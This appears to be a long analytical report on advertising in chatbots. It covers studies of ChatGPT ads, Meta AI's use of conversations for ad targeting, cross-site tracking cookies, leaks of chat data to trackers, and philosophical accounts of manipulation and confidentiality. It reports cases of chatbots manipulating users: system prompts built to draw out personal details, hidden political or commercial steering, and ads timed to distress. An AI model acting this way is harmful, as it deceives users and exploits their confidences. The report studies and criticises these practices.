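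In a second study, SE Ranking, a company that sells marketing tools, tried 50,006 commercial prompts on 20 subjects in the United States and found ads on 25.94% of them, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. The rate is much higher than in the audit, probably because SE Ranking chose prompts with commercial intent. Every ad appeared below the answer, and no answer had ads from more than one advertiser. About one in seven ads was effectively unrelated to the prompt. A shortage of advertisers may be part of the reason, since the best available match can still be a bad one. OpenAI has brought in two outside ad-buying companies to fill empty ad spaces, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

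Deda, who wrote up the study for SE Ranking, also reports that in 96.37% of cases the advertiser was not among the sources for the answer above its ad. One would expect this if the ad and answer systems work separately. But the figure covers only sources, not recommendations, so it would not reveal whether ChatGPT had left one of the advertiser's rivals out of an answer.

The study also found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, slightly more than the average for all subjects. In January and February, OpenAI had said ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics". It made that promise for the duration of the test, and some of the prompts may have been ordinary shopping questions that its filters don't treat as sensitive. By October, the company was describing guardrails that keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive,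 or otherwise unsuitable contexts" (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). That wording covers a person in distress, but it is less clear whether it covers someone comparing painkillers.

Neither study tested directly whether advertising changes ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could do so by asking the same shopping questions before and after a company starts to advertise, and counting how often ChatGPT recommends it. They would also need to track similar companies that don't advertise, because OpenAI updates its models often and any update can change the recommendations. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,600 answers from each period, which is feasible for a team that can run 127,000 conversations. This test would reveal favouritism towards a particular advertiser, but not a general drift towards shopping, which would affect advertisers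 and non-advertisers alike. Detecting that drift would require OpenAI's records of how it trained each model and why it chose to release it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights similarly complains that users cannot check whether OpenAI has adjusted an answer.

### A resignation, a rival's pledge and OpenAI's defence

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the American test began. She explained why that week in a *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026). Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She worried about later versions, because a company that comes to depend on ad revenue has a growing incentive to override its own rules. She gave the example of Facebook, which promised users control over their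 data and a vote on its policies, then backed away from both. She also thought the stakes were higher with a chatbot, because people had confided in ChatGPT believing it had nothing to sell them.

This is a prediction, and the first nine months of ads can't confirm or refute it. OpenAI has not been caught breaking its promise to keep answers independent. But it has moved quickly from simple boxes to conversational ads, and its revenue target for 2030 is a hundred times what the ads were earning in August. Hitzig proposed ways to weaken the incentive, including getting businesses that profit from AI to subsidise free access and setting up independent oversight with the power to bind the company. OpenAI's published principle is a much weaker safeguard because the company can rewrite it by itself.

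A few days before the test, Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think* (2026), pledging to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placement. Its argument was mostly about incentives. If someone mentions that they sleep badly, an assistant can look into stress or habits, but having advertisers would also give it a reason to treat the conversation as a chance to sell something. Anthropic added that even ads kept apart from the answers would encourage a company to aim for more use of its product, though the most helpful conversation may be short.

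The pledge is also good marketing for Anthropic, which promoted it with Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for interrupting personal conversations with sales pitches. The company earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. It left open the possibility of reconsidering the pledge and promised to explain its reasons if it did. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out ads of that kind, and he said Anthropic was selling an expensive product to rich people. In the spring, neither Claude nor Google's Gemini had sponsored buttons in its answers, but Google had not ruled them out, according to Search Engine Land (2026).

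OpenAI's strongest defence is that ads fund access for people who can't pay. Every message to a large model costs money to answer, so a free plan without ads has to be worse, smaller or subsidised by someone else. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) supports part of this defence with an economic model of a single company that chooses its chatbot's quality, the amount of advertising and the price of each plan. In this model, advertising can fund a useful service for people who would get nothing if the company sold only subscriptions.

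Other users lose, including some who never see an ad. Suppose a customer values an ad-free plan at $30 a month and a cheaper plan, which costs $8, at $15. The cheaper plan leaves the customer $7 better off, so the company can charge at most $23 for the ad-free one. If ads reduce the cheaper plan's value to $12, it leaves the customer only $4 better off, and the company can raise the ad-free price to $26 without improving anything. Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate cap on advertising can be better for consumers as a whole than either a ban or no limit. The company they model has no competitors, but an OpenAI customer annoyed by a higher price could switch to Claude or Gemini.

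OpenAI's other defence is that users don't seem to mind. On 26 March, about six weeks into the test, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. It gave no figures in that update, and people may also leave an ad in place because they have learned to ignore it. Even if trust is as steady as OpenAI says, the answers may not be independent, because people wouldn't lose trust over influence they hadn't noticed. When Tang and colleagues put unlabelled ads into a chatbot's replies, people rated those replies as more credible than replies without ads.

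## Personal disclosures as advertising data at Meta and OpenAI

Suppose a woman in Denver tells a chatbot that she is getting divorced and asks how much rent she can afford on $62,000 a year, ideally near her daughter's school. She might have typed only "average rent Denver" into a search engine. People get better answers from a chatbot when they explain their circumstances, so its operator also learns her income and family situation.

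OpenAI's *Ad policies* give some idea of what else people confide. They exclude ads from conversations that reveal a real person's grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing or serious financial hardship, among other troubles. Such conversations may be a small share of the total, but ChatGPT has so many users that even a small share involves many people.

Operators can also infer things that users haven't said. OpenAI predicts whether an account holder is under 18 partly from when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. The survey experiments by Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models can infer a questioner's politics from a list of questions alone. A model could predict from the Denver message that the woman will soon need furniture and perhaps a lawyer. Some of these predictions will be wrong, but they are useful to advertisers if they are more accurate than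 chance.

An operator could also get people to disclose more. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 502 people in which some chatbots had system prompts that used various strategies to draw out personal details. These chatbots collected significantly more personal information than ordinary ones. The most effective prompts relied on the give and take of friendly conversation, and participants saw little risk in chatbots that used them. A company that chooses ads based on conversations can make money from the extra details, though the trial doesn't show that Meta or OpenAI draws them out this way.

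### Meta AI

The campaign group Privacy International warned in its November 2024 article *From chatbots to adbots* that chat logs could become a rich source of data for targeted ads. Microsoft was already planning to choose ads in its Copilot chatbot based on the whole session instead of just the latest prompt.

In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads, posts and short videos they see across its services, including Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2025). The change took effect on 16 December 2025 and covers both text and voice conversations. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see friends' posts about trails, suggestions for hiking groups and ads for boots. At the time of the announcement, more than a billion people used Meta AI every month.

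Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea, and did not use conversations from before 16 December. People elsewhere could not opt out, so the only way to keep their conversations out of ad targeting was not to use Meta AI, as MacRumors (2025) pointed out. Meta directed users to its Ads Preferences, where they can adjust what they see but can't stop the company from learning about them through their chats. They can limit which accounts the information is used across, because Meta combines data only across accounts that a person has added to the same Accounts Center, its shared settings page. For example, someone who keeps WhatsApp out of it won't get Instagram ads based on WhatsApp chats with Meta AI.

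Meta defends this as a small extension of what it already does. Likes and posts have long determined what people see on Facebook, and Meta argues that many people expect their activity to make the service more relevant. That is reasonable for hiking, because liking a hiking page and asking a chatbot for a route show much the same interest. The argument is less convincing for the woman in Denver, who may have told the chatbot about her divorce before telling her friends and probably wouldn't have liked a divorce lawyer's page on Facebook.

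Meta excludes some topics from ad targeting: religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. The list closely follows *special-category data*, the kinds of personal information that EU law protects most strictly. Divorce, income and children are not on it. Meta could therefore use the Denver conversation to show the woman ads for apartments, moving companies or family lawyers.

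If she added that the divorce had made her depressed, Meta's rule would bar ads based on her health, but presumably not ads based on her need for a new home. Meta did not explain how its software separates the two when they come up in the same message. It also said only that it doesn't use these topics to show people ads, and gave no such assurance about the posts and groups it recommends.

Instagram's privacy policy permits wider uses. According to Open Terms Archive's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Meta can use the content of messages to its AI to personalise ads on Meta Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. It can also use them for research and to share information with others, including law enforcement. Instagram also removed a statement that it would not share identifying information, such as a username, with third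 parties unless the user had included it in a message to the AI. The removal doesn't prove that Instagram now shares usernames.

### Which chats affect ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI always considers the current chat when it chooses an ad for ChatGPT. Two settings determine what else it can use. "Personalize ads" controls *ad personalisation*, which means choosing ads based on information about the person as well as the current topic. "Past chats and memory" controls whether that information includes earlier conversations and stored facts. The table shows the combinations for users in places where personalised ads are available.

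| Situation | Current chat | Ads the user has clicked or hidden | Past chats and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings on | Used | Used | Used |
| Personalisation on, past chats and memory off | Used | Used | Not used |
| Personalisation off | Used | Not used | Not used |
| Temporary Chat, or the free plan with ads switched off | No ads | No ads | No ads |

If the woman in Denver has both settings on and asks for a pasta recipe a week later, OpenAI can use what she said about moving to choose the ad below the recipe. With personalisation off, it can use only the recipe chat and basic facts such as her general location. But if she mentions the divorce again while asking about pasta, OpenAI can use that too, because it is part of the current chat.

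The material OpenAI uses to personalise ads also includes ChatGPT's own "personalized model responses". For example, ChatGPT might remember the divorce and suggest a recipe for one adult and a child, and the ad system could then use that reply to choose an ad.

Users can delete the record of ads they have interacted with and the topics OpenAI uses to choose ads for them. OpenAI then stops using this data and removes it from its servers within 30 days. The chats remain, so if someone clears the ads data but leaves past chats switched on, the ad system could still use what they said about the divorce.

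### Past chats in Europe

Two articles published on 31 August 2026 gave European users opposite impressions of whether ChatGPT uses earlier chats to choose ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote that what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats "doesn't come into it, at least not yet". Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, replied to similar reports that earlier chats do affect which ads people see if they consent to personalised ads.

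OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated a week before, allows the company to use past chats to choose ads if the user consents and personalisation is available and switched on. Without consent, the user gets "generic" ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. According to OpenAI's help page, personalised ads are not initially available in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Cornelißen is therefore right about what the policy allows, and Pogorelec is right about what happens in those countries for now. The policy also covers the UK, which is not on OpenAI's list of places without personalised ads.

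Even a generic ad can be based on personal information. If the woman lived in Dublin and refused consent, OpenAI could still use her message about rent and divorce to choose an ad in that chat. OpenAI justifies this under "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent.

Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* contrasts this approach with Meta's, which moved to consent for its personalised ads only after regulators rejected its other legal arguments. Clara Westbrook, head of data privacy at the law firm Arbor Law, told Digiday that users of the cheaper plans might feel pressured to pay to avoid ads. The free plan's ad-free option reduces that pressure, though users who choose it may also lose features such as image generation.

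### Where OpenAI bars ads

OpenAI has narrowed its launch promise to keep ads away from health topics. Its help page now refers to "personal health", and the 20 November version of its ad policies refers to a sensitive condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. This rule would allow ads beside some general health questions, which may help explain why the SE Ranking study found so many ads on healthcare prompts.

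The November policies bar ads from conversations that reveal relationship distress or "urgent legal jeopardy", but a passing reference doesn't necessarily rule out an ad. OpenAI considers the subject, whether it is central to the conversation, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation.

The Denver message is a borderline case because its main subject is rent and the divorce is background. OpenAI's system could reasonably treat it as a budgeting question and show an ad for a furniture shop. If the woman wrote that her husband had left and she couldn't stop crying, the rules would bar an ad. Users can't check in advance how OpenAI will classify a conversation, and many people describe serious problems calmly.

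OpenAI also restricts what companies can advertise. It bans ads for dating apps and debt settlement. In the United States, it allows ads from licensed lawyers and considers ads for mortgages and personal loans case by case. A family lawyer could therefore advertise below a practical question about filing papers, provided OpenAI didn't classify the conversation as distress or urgent legal trouble.

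These placement rules determine where ads can appear, not what information OpenAI can use to choose them. They leave open whether a painful conversation that carries no ad can influence an ad in a later chat about recipes. Meta's exclusions address that problem more directly because they bar health, though not divorce, as a reason for showing an ad anywhere on its services.

### "Advertisers cannot read chats"

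OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or precise locations. Advertisers get totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad. OpenAI's own software processes the conversation and chooses an ad for the advertiser, so a moving company can reach the woman in Denver without seeing her chat. Users could easily misread the promise to mean that their chats play no part in choosing the ads.

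Keeping chats from advertisers still matters. It stops a landlord who advertises on ChatGPT from searching for people going through a divorce or finding out that a particular applicant's income has fallen, both of which a company could do if it bought complete conversations.

However, an advertiser can infer from a click what a person was discussing. For example, a law firm could run an ad aimed at conversations about divorce and link it to a web page that it uses for nothing else. Anyone who arrives on that page has probably been discussing divorce with ChatGPT. If a visitor then fills in the contact form, the firm can connect this guess to their name, even though OpenAI never shared the chat. The guess could be wrong, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee that an ad will appear only in the conversations an advertiser describes. OpenAI also lets people message some advertisers through an ad,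 and those advertisers can read those messages.

### 404 Media's test ads

The journalist Joseph Cox bought two ads for the news site 404 Media to see what information advertisers can use (Cox 2026, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*). Both ads told users that ChatGPT "isn't private" and linked to an article about contractors who read real users' chats for OpenAI.

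Advertisers use context hints to tell OpenAI's system which conversations suit an ad. Cox asked for people discussing privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT itself, or current technology and AI. A divorce lawyer could presumably ask for people who are working out how to divide a house.

Advertisers can also upload a list of people they already know about. OpenAI accepts email addresses, phone numbers and Android advertising IDs, and checks which belong to ChatGPT users. Advertisers can hash the emails and phone numbers first, which turns each one into a scrambled code. The same address or number always produces the same code, so OpenAI can still identify its users by comparing the uploaded codes with codes for the contact details it already has. Hashing hides an address or number only from someone who doesn't already know it.

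OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* describes three uses for these lists. An advertiser can show ads only to people on the list, keep ads away from them, or multiply its maximum bid by anything from 0.1 to 10 when one of them is using ChatGPT. If a furniture chain normally bids up to $4 and sets a multiplier of 5 for customers who have recently changed address, it can bid up to $20 for them. If the woman in Denver is on that list, both her chat and her shopping history make her more likely to see the chain's ad.

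OpenAI requires an advertiser's uploaded list to match at least 25,000 users before the advertiser can target them or adjust bids for them. The list usually has to be longer than that, because OpenAI can't identify everyone on it as a user. PPC Land, an advertising news site, explains that a very small list would show ads to only a handful of identifiable people. OpenAI originally applied the minimum to every list, but it now lets advertisers use smaller lists to exclude people from seeing an ad. The minimum makes it hard to single out one person, but it does much less to protect a fact that 25,000 people share, such as having been customers of the same debt adviser.

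OpenAI told Cox that it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list "does not, by itself, cause an ad to be shown". The ad must also meet OpenAI's other requirements and win the auction, but being on the list can decide whether the person is eligible to see it. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked whether it hashes the raw emails and phone numbers that advertisers upload. List matching is fairly standard in the industry, as Cox acknowledges, but combining it with what people type into a chatbot is unusual.

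### A cookie that follows users to other websites

OpenAI can also learn about people from websites they visit outside ChatGPT. Advertisers put a small piece of OpenAI's code on their own sites to find out whether ads lead to sales, as many already do with code from Meta and Google. A security researcher examined several months of traffic from this code, covering 1,029 website addresses, and reproduced the process on an Android phone. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, describes how it works:

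1. While someone is using ChatGPT, the site generates a random identifier and OpenAI links it to the person's account.
2. The browser saves the identifier as a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends back to OpenAI with later requests. The cookie lasts for up to a year.
3. When the person visits an advertiser's site, the browser loads OpenAI's code from OpenAI's servers and sends the cookie with the request. OpenAI can then connect the visit to the ChatGPT account.

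Browsers block many of a company's cookies on other companies' sites. On the advertisers' pages, the browser on Buchodi's phone blocked OpenAI's other cookies but sent this one, because OpenAI had set it to work across sites. The phone sent the same identifier from 12 commercial sites, including Wayfair, HelloFresh and Coursera. The method also worked for people who had logged out of ChatGPT, but the identifier was then linked to a device instead of an account.

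The code can also collect the address of the page, purchases and contact details that the visitor enters. It hashes names, emails and phone numbers, but sends the city and postal code unhashed. OpenAI's settings block fields such as passwords, dates of birth and diagnoses, but some of the page addresses in Buchodi's data named a medical condition or led to a form for starting a lawsuit. If the woman in Denver read a law firm's page about child custody and the firm used OpenAI's code, OpenAI could learn about her divorce even if she had never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

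This analysis shows that OpenAI can link the visits to an account, but not that it uses every visit to choose ads. In its European policy, OpenAI says it receives information from advertisers, such as purchases, and can use it to make ads more relevant if the user consents. Only about one ChatGPT session in five set up the linking method, and it doesn't work on iPhones, where browsers block this kind of cookie. Buchodi did not test Chrome on desktop computers.

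OpenAI asks users separately about analytics and marketing cookies, and lists this one under analytics, so someone who accepts analytics cookies but refuses marketing ones would seem to get it. Buchodi asked the company on 14 September whether this was so and why it had classified the cookie as analytics. The support team said it would share the observations internally, but answered neither question.

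### Trackers on chatbot sites

OpenAI also shares cookie and device IDs with marketing partners, according to The Keyword's account of its US privacy policy of 30 April 2026. Marketing cookies were on by default for free users, who could switch them off. OpenAI says this sharing helps it advertise its own products elsewhere, for example by showing free users ads for a paid plan. Choosing the ads shown inside ChatGPT is a separate process.

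Chatbot services also send data through trackers, pieces of code from analytics and advertising companies that record what visitors do on a site. In May 2026, researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, typed questions about a medical condition into nine chatbot services in Spain and recorded where the websites and Android apps sent data. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all nine contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. The nine included Claude, so Anthropic's pledge to keep ads out of its chatbot does not mean the service has no trackers.

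Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent third parties some combination of conversation URLs, automatically generated titles, prompts and screenshots, often with a user identifier. When someone shared a Grok conversation, for example, TikTok's tracker received a screenshot of it. Rejecting non-essential cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. That figure counts services, not the amount of data they received, and some may have had ordinary technical purposes. The researchers also counted Google's analytics as a third party in Google's own Gemini, so not every third party was a separate company.

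Much of this leakage may be accidental. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a similar study, traced leaks to the code responsible. Many chatbots summarise a conversation in a short title and use it as the title of the web page, which analytics code routinely collects. The study also found verbatim prompts among the leaked data. A substantial number of services leaked users' registered email addresses, which could link a sensitive topic to a named person.

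IMDEA Networks had released earlier results in May, which its *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* calls preliminary. The blogger ndurner argues in *LeakyLM* that the researchers presented them too dramatically. A tracker could have used a leaked address to open the conversation only with Grok and some versions of Perplexity, and the researchers had no evidence that any tracker had done so. The May tests found a more limited problem with ChatGPT, whose site sent chat titles to Google Analytics when free users were logged in, whether or not they had accepted cookies. A title such as "Renting after divorce" would disclose what the woman in Denver had confided, even if nobody opened the chat.

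## Manipulation, confidences and the duty of loyalty

Suppose the woman in Denver sees an ad for a furniture shop below her pasta recipe and realises that ChatGPT chose it because of what she wrote about her divorce. Nobody has lied to her, no advertiser has read her chat, and the ad is labelled. If she still feels wronged, she might say that the operator manipulated her, or that it misused something she told it in confidence. The misuse could be wrong even if she ignored the ad.

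### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), substantially revised in March 2026, sorts most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Three particular accounts are useful for judging chatbots.

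*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. People rarely know everything that affects their choices, so the definition covers only influences that someone means to hide, including those that exploit assumptions people can normally rely on. For example, smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can safely assume that health officials want them to quit. If alcohol companies had secretly paid for the warnings to get people to drink instead, the same picture would be manipulative. Manipulators often exploit weaknesses and target particular people, which makes the manipulation worse, but the definition requires only that the influence be hidden.

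In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016), the co-author of *Nudge*, calls an action manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", whether or not it is hidden. Susser and colleagues object that the word "sufficiently" leaves open how much reflection is enough, which people with different values will disagree about.

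The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a third account in 1996. In his view, a person's beliefs should ideally be true, their desires should be for things they have reason to want, and their emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them, so a person who sincerely passes on a falsehood is not being manipulative.

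Three invented cases show where the accounts differ. In the first, an operator secretly instructs its chatbot to mention the cost to employers whenever wages come up, and every answer is accurate. In the second, a user writes that she can't stop crying and then sees a labelled ad for an expensive wellness retreat. OpenAI's current rules would bar this ad. In the third, a chatbot tells the user that it will argue for a universal basic income and then does so.

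| Case | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Falling short of ideals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed lean | Manipulative if the operator means to hide it | Unclear, since the answers give reasons | Manipulative if the operator thinks the emphasis is misleading |
| Labelled ad timed to distress | Manipulative if she can't tell why it appeared then | Probably manipulative | Depends on what the ad leads her to feel or want |
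| Openly persuasive chatbot | Not manipulative unless it deceives | Usually not manipulative | Manipulative if it uses arguments the operator thinks are bad |

The undisclosed lean is hard to classify under Sunstein's account of manipulation. Readers do think about the arguments they get, but someone else has chosen those arguments. The slanted writing assistant is easier to condemn, because it changed the views even of people who accepted none of its suggestions.

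On Noggle's account, the operator's sincerity matters. If Musk really believed that the media were biased, instructing Grok to assume so was an attempt to bring users closer to the truth. An operator that takes money to recommend Alder while knowing of a cheaper fund has no such excuse. Susser and colleagues would treat the two cases alike if both operators deliberately hid their influence. Their test is more practical for users, who can't check what an operator sincerely believes.

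But defining manipulation as hidden influence can also mean condemning harmless behaviour. In one of Susser and colleagues' examples, your friends know that you worry about your weight and have been meaning to drink less. They post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, hoping you will see them, and you decide not to drink that evening. Susser and colleagues say your friends have manipulated you, though many people would consider them tactful.

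The idea of timing ads to distress caused controversy in 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook replied that the analysis helped marketers understand how people express themselves and was not for targeting ads. Susser and colleagues consider the practice described in the document "manipulative beyond any doubt", because few teenagers would know why they were seeing a particular ad at that moment.

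By the same reasoning, a "Sponsored" label isn't enough, because it identifies the ad as paid but doesn't explain its timing. If the label added "because you seem upset", the influence would no longer be hidden, so on this account it wouldn't be manipulation. But the ad would still reach the user when she was least able to think clearly about an expensive purchase, so Sunstein's account explains the problem better. On Noggle's account, what the ad offers matters. An ad for a retreat that promises to cure heartbreak gives her a poor reason to spend money, whereas one for a licensed counsellor might meet a real need.

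Susser and colleagues would not normally call the openly persuasive chatbot manipulative. People who know that someone is trying to influence them can allow for it, and if they give in to a bad argument, the decision is still their own. One objection is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are also done in the open, and most people call them manipulative.

Disclosing a chatbot's slant also doesn't help users work out which of its claims to trust. Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive could also make them less accurate. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for one side may still assume its statistics are real. An operator that knowingly exploits this assumption is deceiving people, even if it has disclosed the slant.

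### Manipulation that nobody planned

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation and Noggle's both require someone to intend the influence, but a chatbot can steer people without anyone intending it. For example, raters may reward one political emphasis because it sounds kinder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever sells the most or wins a candidate the most votes. Such an algorithm could end up using tactics that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them.

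Some philosophers would drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, and others would say that a machine manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain result and doesn't care whether the method gives people real reasons. On a related view, a designer who took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour is responsible for it.

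The last two approaches suit chatbots best. If manipulation required a deliberate plan, an operator could avoid the charge by never checking what its training had produced. A duty of care would require the operator to check, and the tests for political bias that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 show that such checks are possible. The drawback is that carelessness also includes things like sloppy advice about tents, which few people would call manipulative.

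Recent books disagree about whether a precise definition of manipulation is worth having. Noggle's "Mistake Account" (2025) treats manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or giving in against one's better judgment, so the account covers nagging as well as trickery. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and that an influence is more manipulative the more it exploits weaknesses, lacks transparency, has unwanted effects and departs from what people would expect in the situation. Cohen also thinks much manipulation is harmless and even helps people get along.

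Cohen's approach can compare how manipulative chatbots are without first defining exactly where manipulation begins. A fixed instruction to mention Alder first is somewhat manipulative, and using a saver's remembered fear of losing money to sell Alder's guaranteed fund is more so. In 2025, Sunstein proposed a legal right against manipulation and argued that an approximate definition would be enough if it identified the forms worth regulating.

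### "You can't not manipulate"

An operator could answer all these charges with the argument from *Nudge* that choice architecture is unavoidable. A chatbot has to learn from some text, follow some standard for a good answer, and mention one fund before another. In *Manipulating System 2 and the Illusion of Caveat Emptor*, a reply to Sunstein, the marketing scholar van Osselaer points out that the order and context of information affect choices in ways people often don't notice. Van Osselaer writes that if manipulation means influence without enough reflection, one might conclude that "you can't not manipulate".

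The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample set in a crowded subway car. Jones, who is on the way to a job interview, can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. Jones isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a chatbot has to name some fund first, but the operator doesn't have to sell that position.

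Because some influence is unavoidable, operators can't be blamed merely for having it. Critics need to object to how an operator chooses among the available arrangements. A chatbot could list funds by fee, in random order or by whatever the user says matters most. Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should serve the people being nudged, and an order based on advertisers' payments would do that only by luck.

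Making money from an arrangement isn't wrong in itself. If a tent maker pays to reach a family that needs a tent, the family and the operator can both gain. The problem arises when their interests conflict and the operator's interest decides the outcome, as with the sponsored flights that cost twice as much. A useful check is whether the arrangement would still work if the operator told users the reason for it. Listing the cheapest fund first would pass this check, but listing Alder first because it pays the operator probably wouldn't.

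The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates people for their own good still imposes an end on them, namely that they reach a certain goal. An operator that secretly steered every saver to the best fund would do less damage than one that sold the recommendation, but it would still be making a choice that the savers thought was theirs.

### A small push for a million people

In most of the experiments, steering changed only a minority of decisions, and for covert political steering the number was close to zero. Even such a small effect can still wrong people. Suppose a hidden lean changes the votes of 1% of a million users. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that it happens only if it works. On this view, the operator manipulated 10,000 people, whom nobody can identify, and exposed the other 990,000 to a manipulative practice.

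Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong apart from any harm it does, because it interferes with people's ability to make up their own minds, or treats them as devices to operate instead of people to reason with. The operator tried to manipulate all million users, and even a failed attempt can be disrespectful. If only harm mattered, the 990,000 users it failed to sway would have little to complain about. The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees that autonomy is the issue. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that some manipulation, such as in courtship, is benign.

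Financial harm is easier to add up. If a biased recommendation cost 10 million savers $3 each a year, they would lose $30 million in total, but no saver would have much reason to sue. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) explain that in American privacy cases, a company that causes small injuries to millions of people can argue that each injury is too trivial to matter, although the company's own value comes from billions of even smaller transactions.

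In an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a thousand torturers each add an imperceptible amount to every victim's pain, so each can claim to have made no difference. The operator of a chatbot doesn't have even this excuse, because one company causes the whole effect and is therefore responsible for the $30 million, even if no saver notices the $3.

If a chatbot's hidden steering decided a close election, it would wrong the losing candidate and everyone who had to live under the result, including many people who never used the chatbot. Susser and colleagues think manipulation in politics calls for a stronger response than manipulation in shopping, partly because political decisions have larger consequences. If the steering pushed equal numbers of voters in opposite directions, the result might not change. The voters could still object to the attempt, but the losing candidate would have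 no complaint.

### Something told as if to an adviser

The complaint about confidences doesn't depend on any of this. Nissenbaum, who co-wrote *Online Manipulation*, had earlier set out a theory of privacy called *contextual integrity* in the 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Under this theory, each setting, such as a clinic or a bank, has its own norms about who may share what kind of information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. A flow of information that breaks these norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret.

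If the woman in Denver told a family lawyer about her income and her divorce, the terms would be clear. The lawyer could use the details to advise her and would have to keep them confidential. A lawyer who used them to decide which furniture catalogue to put in the waiting room would break those terms, even without showing the file to the furniture company. OpenAI's promise that advertisers never see chats limits who receives her information but doesn't limit its use to the purpose for which she gave it.

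An adviser is a better comparison than a search engine for the Denver message, because the chatbot needs her circumstances to answer, may ask for more of them, and replies with a judgment about her case. An operator could object that a chatbot isn't a lawyer and has never claimed to be one, and that the norms of search apply instead, since people have typed personal questions into search engines for decades knowing that ads would follow. Contextual integrity can't decide between the two comparisons by itself, because chatbots are too new to have settled norms of their own.

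Nissenbaum's theory also allows new flows of information if they serve the purposes of the setting better than the old ones. When people ask for advice, the purpose is to get good advice, and ads could serve it by paying for answers that some people couldn't otherwise afford. Ads could also undermine that purpose if people left out details such as a divorce or a debt for fear of seeing them reflected in an ad. Nobody appears to have measured how often people do this.

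Operators also point out that users have consented. This defence is stronger for OpenAI, which lets people switch off personalisation, than for Meta, which offers no such choice in most countries. Richards and Hartzog object that people face so many privacy choices that they give up and accept the default, that the company designs the screens on which they choose, and that privacy matters to society as well as to the person who consents. The Denver conversation is also partly about a husband and a daughter who did not consent.

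The argument that ads pay for free access is stronger, but it justifies having ads, not necessarily using old confidences to choose them. An operator could choose ads from the current topic alone, as OpenAI does when personalisation is off, and keep ads out of conversations about painful subjects. It would probably earn less, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to tell whether the loss would force an operator to shrink its free plan.

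### The intention economy

In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge argue that companies which now compete for people's attention will increasingly compete for signals of what people intend to do. Conversation reveals plans early, while someone is still deciding whether to move house or whom to vote for. Chaudhary and Penn expect companies to collect and sell these signals, and to use flattery and emotional closeness to shape people's intentions.

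OpenAI already auctions access to users based on what they seem to want. Sponsored Agents go further by letting an advertiser argue with someone who hasn't yet decided.

There are good reasons to doubt the rest of the prediction. Chaudhary and Penn rely heavily on what technology executives have said they hope to build, which is weak evidence of what will work. Search engines already sell access to people's intentions when they place ads beside the results for searches like "divorce lawyer Denver". In the political experiments, personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. An operator may therefore be much better at detecting an intention than at changing it.

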